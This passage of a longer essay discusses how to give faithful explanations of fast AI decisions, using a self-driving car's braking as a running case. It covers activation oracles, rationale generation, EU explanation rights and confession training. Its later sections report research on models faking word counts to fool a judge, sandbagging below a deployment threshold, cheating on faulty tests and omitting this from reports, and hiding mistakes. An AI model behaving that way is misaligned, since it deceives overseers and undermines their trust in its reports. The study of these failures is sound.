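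Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The internal state rebuilt from the altered descriptions was only slightly less accurate, so the information was probably not in the exact wording. But this doesn't show that the descriptions were true, because a false statement stays false when reworded or translated and can still carry the same information.

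The experiment with false descriptions covered only one small, fairly old model, and even the normally trained autoencoder made implausible claims 92.4% of the time. Autoencoders for larger models did better in Lek and colleagues' check, though about 76% of claims were still unsupported or contradicted for the two largest. The experiment shows that descriptions can be false even when rebuilding is good, but not how false they can be for the largest models.

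### What a state contains and what an action uses

As with a probe, a description may be right that the car's activations contain information about a child even if the car didn't use that information.

Denamganaï tested this distinction on two open models that answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Some prompts contained a hint that changed the model's answer. In others, the same kind of hint pointed to the answer the model would have given without it. The conversations look alike, so you have to run the model again without the hint to tell whether it made a difference.

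A probe on the activations just before the answer could partly distinguish the two cases, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.87. Yet none of the 1,095 descriptions from the same position mentioned a hint. They said what the question was, what topic it covered and that an answer was due. Language models given these descriptions could barely tell whether the hint had caused the answer.

An activation oracle did no better, but Denamganaï gave it only the general request "Describe this text." A direct question about the hint might have worked better. The hint might also have appeared in descriptions from other positions.

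Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. Descriptions became more informative about the hint's influence early in training, but further training and several improvements to the method did not help. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. This is plausible, because measuring the hint's influence requires comparing two runs, and an activation comes from only one. However, Denamganaï's probe suggests that activations can contain some information about this influence that the descriptions leave out.

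To find out whether the car used the information about the child, engineers would still need to intervene on the network. They could change "child in the road" to "clear road" in the description, reconstruct activations from both versions, steer the network with the difference and see whether the car still braked. This resembles activation patching, except that the new activations come from an edited text instead of another run. Even if the car still braked, the information about the child might have influenced the decision through activations at another layer, or the reconstructor might have translated the edit badly.

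### Confidence and blind spots

Engineers would also need to know when to trust a translation. An oracle's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues tested the calibration of four oracles that had to name secret words. The oracles named the correct word in 17% to 65% of cases.

Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. One oracle gave 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer. Asking the same question twenty times and using the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the confidence score worked much better. This gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the method.

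The best results came from giving the oracle a list of 20 possible words and calculating the probability it assigned to each. On some oracles, this more than doubled accuracy. For the car, engineers might list a child, brake lights and glare. But the probabilities always add up to 100%, so if the real cause were missing from the list, a wrong answer would still rank highest. Engineers would also need replays with known causes to check the oracle's calibration.

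Training an oracle on the model it will examine can make it worse at reporting information that model is hiding. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a secret word. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding other words and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word. A probe could still detect the word inside these oracles, so the information had reached them but was missing from their answers.

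The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret. Still, an oracle trained on a single driving policy might likewise learn to leave out something that was present throughout its training.

### Reducing invented details

Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions' claims about the text much more accurate by adding a short final stage of training, in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague. The short stage did not make the descriptions better at revealing whether a hint had caused an answer.

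Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use one model to reconstruct the original text from an activation and another to answer questions using only that reconstruction. Researchers can then see whether a mistake arose in the reconstruction or in the answer. The method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning and 9.3 points more of the details than the best alternative. But recovering the input is less useful for explaining the car's braking, because the car's recordings already show what its sensors detected.

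Lek and colleagues changed the verbalizer's reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that rules out up and down is informative, but the usual reward gives it no credit because the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. Their method, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the real activation and rewards descriptions that help a model remove the noise. If the noisy activation points between up and right, a description that rules out up makes right the better guess. In three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in invented details.

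These studies mostly check claims against the text a model has read. For a car, this would mean comparing descriptions with its camera images. The comparison could expose an invented cyclist, but not a false claim about what the car responded to.

### Has anyone tried this on a control policy?

No published study seems to have tested activation oracles or natural language autoencoders on a robot policy, and probably none has tested them on a driving policy. One difficulty is that both methods normally build the translator from a copy of the model being studied. This works for language models, but a policy that outputs only steering and braking commands cannot write descriptions.

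*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) shows one way around this. It connects a Leela Chess Zero network to a small language model, which receives the chess network's activations at several layers. The language model first learned to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. It then learned to recommend moves and explain them, partly by analysing the positions its candidate moves would lead to. The resulting system, QUEEN, reached an estimated rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730.

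QUEEN explains the moves it recommends itself, which may differ from those the original chess network would choose. Bhaskar and colleagues evaluated the explanations by the strength of the moves, success on puzzles and the coherence of the text. None of these measures whether an explanation matches what the chess network computed. A more direct test would be to patch the activations that represent a future move, as Jenner and colleagues did, and see whether the explanation changed accordingly.

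In robots, it is already a practical problem that activations can contain information that doesn't guide actions. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examines robot policies that receive a new instruction naming a different object. The new target can be recovered from the policies' activations, but this information often fails to redirect the robot, and attention stays on the original object. A translator could therefore correctly report that the activations contain the new target while the robot reaches for the old one.

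## What should a system report when it consulted no reasons?

When a passenger asks why the car braked, the braking policy can't answer, because it outputs only steering and braking commands. A separate program has to turn the available evidence into a few sentences. Some designers make this program talk like a person who had reasons, and others try to base its sentences on what happened inside the network.

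### Explaining a frog's moves as a person would

*Rationalization* (Ehsan and colleagues, 2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had behaved that way. The agent played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a busy road. Agents trained by reinforcement learning don't learn to play it as people do, and most users wouldn't understand a technical account of their moves. Ehsan and colleagues expected human-sounding explanations to be easy to follow and to increase people's confidence in the agent. A program could also produce them in real time, though with some loss of accuracy.

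The researchers taught a program to write such explanations by first having people think aloud while playing. Speech recognition transcribed the comments, and the players could correct the transcripts. A neural network then learned to produce a similar comment for any action the agent took. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) calls the generated comments rationales and states that they "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process".

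The method works with any agent, as long as the program receives the agent's states and actions. This also means the program can't tell apart two agents that make the same move for different reasons. If one agent jumps left to avoid a truck and another jumps left because it has memorised a route, both get the same rationale. The 2019 paper maintains that rationales still provide insight into why an agent acted, but they seem to show only why a person might have made that move.

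*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a later account of Ehsan and colleagues' project, reports that users also judged the agent by its rationales. Their confidence in it depended on qualities such as how much a rationale seemed to explain and how human it sounded. A rationale can have these qualities regardless of what the agent responded to. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of the field, adds that users could not question a rationale or ask for a clearer one. Even if they could, the program could only have produced another plausible comment.

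### Explanations from inside a driving network

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim and colleagues (2018) wanted to produce introspective explanations, which are based on the system's internal state and describe what caused its behaviour, rather than rationalizations. They trained one network to drive and another to write explanations, and encouraged the second to attend to the same parts of the image as the first.

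Kim and colleagues trained their system on explanations from people who watched dashboard videos of human drivers. They acknowledge that these explanations were often rationalizations, since the observers had not been driving. Aligning the two networks' attention generally made the system's explanations match the observers' more closely. The experiment therefore measured how plausible the explanations were, not whether the system's driving depended on what they mentioned.

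Both approaches have successors. XPeng's driving model learned its short reason codes from other models' guesses about why a recorded car had acted, much as the Frogger program learned from people's comments. Guo and colleagues' language model instead learned to explain itself from the results of running it with and without a hint. These results are better examples to learn from because they show what made a difference to the model's answer.

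### The parts of an honest report

An honest report on a fast decision should include:

- what the system did, and when
- whether it weighed any reasons first, or that nobody knows
- which possible causes engineers tested by rerunning the decision with changed inputs, and how often the action changed
- which possible causes they did not test
- what in the system's training helps to explain the decision
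- who or what produced the report, when, and from which data
- how accurate reports produced in the same way have proved to be

The car may have weighed reasons even though it produced no text. The chess and Sokoban networks also produced no text, and both used information about future moves. Engineers could rule this out only if they had traced the whole decision, which is possible for a small decision tree that brakes after a single test. For a large network, the accurate statement will usually be that the car wrote no reasons and that nobody knows whether it compared options internally.

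The tests also need some care. Unless a policy involves random draws, it gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Rerunning the recorded scene without the child therefore gives a single yes or no. This is the most direct answer to the passenger's question, but it might depend on some quirk of the edited image. Engineers can check by varying the scene slightly, for instance by moving the van a few centimetres, and counting how often the car brakes. If p₁ is the share of versions with the child in which it brakes, and p₀ is the share without the child, then

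effect = p₁ − p₀

Suppose the car brakes in 198 of 200 versions with the child and 31 of 200 without. The effect is 99% − 15.5% = 83.5 percentage points. If engineers chose the two sets of variations independently, this estimate could be off by about 5 points in either direction by chance. That margin doesn't cover editing mistakes, such as removing the child's shadow along with the child, so the report should also state what each edit changed.

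The number of reruns matters even when the result looks clear. If the car never brakes in 10 reruns without the child, it might still brake in up to 26% of such scenes, at a 95% confidence level. After 200 reruns without braking, that upper limit is about 1.5%.

To find out how accurate their reports are, engineers need decisions whose causes they already know. They could train copies of the policy to brake for blue vans, for example, and see whether their procedure identifies the van as the cause. They should also apply Nisbett and Wilson's test by asking people who have seen only the video to guess the cause. A good score on these copies might not carry over to the original policy, because the causes of its decisions may be harder to find.

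### Two reports on the same stop

Here is the kind of answer a rationale generator might give the passenger:

> I saw a child step out from behind the van. I thought about steering around the child, but there was a cyclist in the next lane, so I decided braking was safest.

If there really was a child, a van and a cyclist, this report's claims about the street are true. The rest of its claims are unsupported, because the program that wrote it had no evidence that the car considered steering around the child or that the cyclist made any difference.

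An honest report might read as follows. All the numbers are invented.

> At 16:02 the car braked hard from 40 km/h and stopped in 1.6 seconds, mainly because a child was in the road. The car wrote no reasons before it braked, so engineers reran the decision with parts of the scene changed. When they removed the child from the camera and lidar recordings but left the child's shadow, the car did not brake. They also tested the brake lights of the car ahead, because the policy had trained on many scenes in which pedestrians stepped out from behind parked vehicles, and the car ahead was braking in 70% of them. Across 200 slightly different versions of each scene, the car braked in 198 with nothing removed, 31 without the child, 195 with the brake lights off, and 6 with both changes. It braked in 189 when a dark coat replaced the child's reflective jacket. Nobody has tested whether the car's network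 compared braking with swerving, or whether the parked van affected the decision. A program ran these tests four hours after the stop, and a language model wrote this summary from the results. In 100 trials with causes that engineers had planted, the same procedure identified the right cause 86 times, compared with 64 for people who had only watched the video.

This report still gives the passenger a reason. The dark-coat test suggests the car responded to the child and not just to the jacket's reflection, so the child can count as an operative reason. The brake lights could also sometimes make the car brake without the child, since switching them off after removing the child reduced stops from 31 to 6. If engineers had switched off only the lights and left the child in the scene, they would have found almost no effect.

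The honest report refers to "the car", while the rationalizing one uses "I". The first person is misleading here because the program that writes the report is separate from the policy that braked.

Few passengers would want to read all of this, so a voice assistant could give them the first paragraph and offer the rest. It couldn't give them the test results straight away. But an honest answer that claims less can be as fast as a rationalization, which Ehsan and colleagues valued for its speed. The assistant could say, "The car braked hard. It had detected a pedestrian, but nobody has tested yet whether that was the cause."

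### If the network looked ahead

If engineers search the braking network for signs that it evaluated swerving, what they establish determines which claims the report can include.

| What the engineers found | What the report can state |
|---|---|
| They searched certain layers and found nothing | "Engineers looked for signs that the network considered swerving and found none in the layers they searched." |
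| A probe could tell from the activations where a swerve would lead | "The network had information about where a swerve would lead. Engineers don't know whether it used this information." |
| Patching in activations from a scene with an empty lane made the car swerve in 120 of 200 reruns | "The car braked instead of swerving partly because of what was in the next lane." |
| They also found activations that represent how good each option is, and changing these changed the choice | "The network compared braking with swerving, and braking came out ahead." |

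The third result would support part of the rationalizing report, but the engineers would need to check that the patched activations represented the outcome of a swerve rather than just an empty lane. Otherwise the policy might have learned to brake whenever the next lane is occupied, without representing a swerve. Only the last result would justify telling the passenger that the car had weighed its options. Nobody has found all of this in the chess or Sokoban networks, let alone in a driving policy.

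### Do listeners want reasons?

One objection to honest reports is that people don't think about cars in terms of reruns and percentages. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) describes a study in which some people wrote explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour and others evaluated them. The main finding was that people attributed purpose to the car when explaining what it did. If listeners naturally think in terms of purposes, a report that avoids them may leave listeners unsatisfied, or they may supply a purpose of their own.

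An honest report can still mention purposes, though. "The car braked to avoid hitting the child" is a natural way to say that the child's presence made the car brake and that braking prevented a collision. It is misleading if the passenger takes it to mean that the car represented the collision in advance or cared about the child. "The car braked because there was a child in the road" avoids this problem and sounds almost as natural.

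People also want explanations for different purposes. The same study offered participants several reasons for wanting one, such as predicting what the car would do next, finding out why it hadn't done something else, and learning what it would have done in different circumstances. The reruns serve the last purpose directly. They help with prediction too, because a passenger who learns that the car also brakes for children in dark coats knows more about how it will behave at night.

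A list of causes can still be unhelpful. If engineers tested 40 objects and 37 made no difference, a passenger doesn't need to hear about all 37. But a selective report can also mislead, for example by including the child but leaving out the brake lights. A sensible rule would be to mention every cause with a large effect and any plausible cause that nobody has tested, and to keep the full list for investigators.

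A report should also be judged by whether it helps a passenger or safety driver rely on the car more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong, not by whether people like it. A rationale generator can't help much with this if its explanations sound equally good either way. Suppose the car brakes for a child in one scene and for glare in another, where a child is standing on the pavement. A generator that mentions the child both times will increase people's confidence in both decisions. To test for this, researchers would have to give people explanations of good and bad decisions and count how often they correctly overrule the system, not just ask how confident they feel.

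### Can confabulation be useful?

Bortolotti accepts that giving ungrounded explanations, or confabulating, has drawbacks, but argues that it also helps people see themselves as competent agents with fairly stable preferences. She thinks this makes them more likely to persist with their goals. She cites research in which job-seeking graduates who played down how much their preferences had changed felt better about their prospects and were more likely to get desirable offers.

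Confabulation also keeps a conversation going. If a company director explains that she hired Tim because he was more confident than Arya, a colleague who attended both interviews can reply that Arya was just as confident, and the director might then reconsider. If she had said she chose at random, they would have had nothing to discuss.

The benefits to a person's self-image probably don't carry over to a braking policy, which has no motivation that a good story could sustain, but the benefit to conversation might. A passenger who hears that the car braked for a child can object that the child was still on the pavement. But people can raise more useful objections to an honest report, such as that nobody tested the van, because it lists the tests and the gaps.

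Bortolotti also relies on the fact that people usually can't access the true causes of their choices, so the alternative to confabulating is often to give no explanation. Engineers are in a better position because they can rerun a recorded braking decision with one factor changed and everything else held constant, which isn't possible with a shopper's choice of stockings. The case for a comforting story is weaker when some computing time can produce a true explanation.

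Her account of the harms does apply to cars. A confabulated explanation often leads people to adopt further unsupported beliefs. The director, for example, comes to believe that Arya lacks confidence. The explanation does less harm when the details it mentions are true, as when someone praises the softness of a nightgown that really is softer than the others. The rationalizing report is like this, since there really was a child. But it still encourages the passenger to believe that the car notices cyclists and weighs its options, and the passenger may rely on that belief the next time the car has to choose between braking and swerving.

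Bortolotti points out that "I don't know" can mean either that there is an answer the speaker doesn't have or that the choice had no reason. The first meaning invites further discussion, while the second tends to end it. A report on a fast decision should make clear which meaning applies. For example, "Nobody has tested why the car braked" invites an investigation, while "A random draw decided between passing on the left and on the right" means that there is no further reason to find.

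### What European law requires

A similar problem arose in credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the firm told her it had weighted certain data about her equally and gave her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information, which would have justified offering her the contract, didn't match the facts.

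The Court of Justice ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful as well as clear. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't refuse to explain a decision just because the calculation is complicated. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the company has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

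The Court also suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is close to rerunning a decision with changed inputs. A list of attributions could fall short, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that many popular attribution methods can't reliably predict the effect of such changes.

The Austrian court worried that a right to an explanation would be useless if nobody could tell whether the explanation was true. Its appointed expert wanted the firm to disclose, among other things, the scores it had produced with the same rule during the six months before and after the woman's assessment, so that she could check for consistency. The Court of Justice's ruling did not set out a general test of accuracy. A record of how often a company's explanations had correctly predicted the effects of changed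 data would help show whether they were accurate.

The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, when an organisation bases certain decisions on the output of a high-risk AI system, anyone significantly affected can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This wording is less demanding than the Court's, because an organisation could accurately describe the system's role without explaining how the system reached its output. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

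The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. In the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems in areas such as employment and education as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is not in the postponed chapter. Read literally, the right is therefore already in force, but it depends on a classification that does not apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone could successfully use the right before then.

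Neither rule fits the braking car well. The Court's ruling concerns decisions made about people using their personal data, and Article 86 covers a list of uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services. Still, a developer could explain a hard stop by the Court's standard, which is to describe concisely what actually determined the result and what would have changed it.

### Training models to confess

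Developers also want models to be honest about what they have done. In unreleased instructions, Waymo told its assistant not to invent answers, but an instruction works only if the model follows it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train honesty directly.

After a model has answered, it receives a separate request for a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated can therefore earn a reward for admitting it without losing any reward it got by cheating.

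In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even though the real counts were different, which could fool a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement. When OpenAI deliberately trained a model with such a judge, the model exploited the judge more in its answers over time, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed to nearly all its failures.

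Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Taken literally, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of those violations. Confessions also worked when the model answered without a chain of thought, so the method could apply to fast decisions.

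But a confession mainly covers whether the model did something wrong, not why. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, report a test in which the prompt said that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. Some models then gave wrong answers on purpose. When confessing, they often admitted that the answers were wrong but didn't mention trying to stay below the limit. In another comparison, confessions were often less useful than the chain of thought for detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer. Barak and colleagues add that a model might confess honestly to what developers ask about and leave out problems the developers didn't think of.

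They expect training to favor honesty because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a convincing lie. That is reasonable for word counts, which a judge can check once the model has pointed out the mistake, but less so for causes. Suppose the car braked because of the lights ahead. If a judge would accept that explanation 60% of the time, but would accept "there was a child in the road" 95% of the time because it sounds more natural (both numbers are invented), training would reward the false explanation. The model could give it without making up an elaborate story.

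Barak and colleagues think a model may have an advantage in confessing because it can use its activations from the original answer. They haven't yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about another model's.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps the honest reporter separate, in a small set of extra parameters that developers switch off while the model does its normal work. Training the reporter therefore can't change the model's ordinary behaviour. With this design, engineers could improve a car's reports without retesting its braking. The paper also describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more willing to admit hidden goals.

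A model that readily admits faults isn't necessarily accurate, though. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as making up citations. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four of these traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model whose detailed confession matched none of the quirks the researchers had implanted in other models. The details depended largely on the question. A passenger who asks "Did you brake because of the glare?" could get a false confession in the same way.

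Reports may also be least complete when people most need them. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied 44 model versions on tasks whose instructions conflicted with faulty tests, so models could either follow the instructions or cheat to pass the tests. After correction for errors in the automatic scoring, models mentioned the conflict in an estimated 83% or so of their final reports when they had not cheated, but in only about 51% when they had. An accuracy record based mostly on good decisions would therefore overstate how reliable reports are on bad ones. The problem persists in practice. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reports six cases in which OpenAI's models hid mistakes or made up data.

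For fast decisions, the most promising change would be to give the judge the results of reruns. If the car still brakes in a rerun without the child, but doesn't brake in one with the lights ahead turned off, the judge can reject "there was a child in the road" even if it sounds natural. Guo and colleagues' training worked on a similar principle. Giving the judge reruns would reward accurate reports only about causes that engineers had thought to test, so the model would also have to learn to report when nobody had tested a cause.
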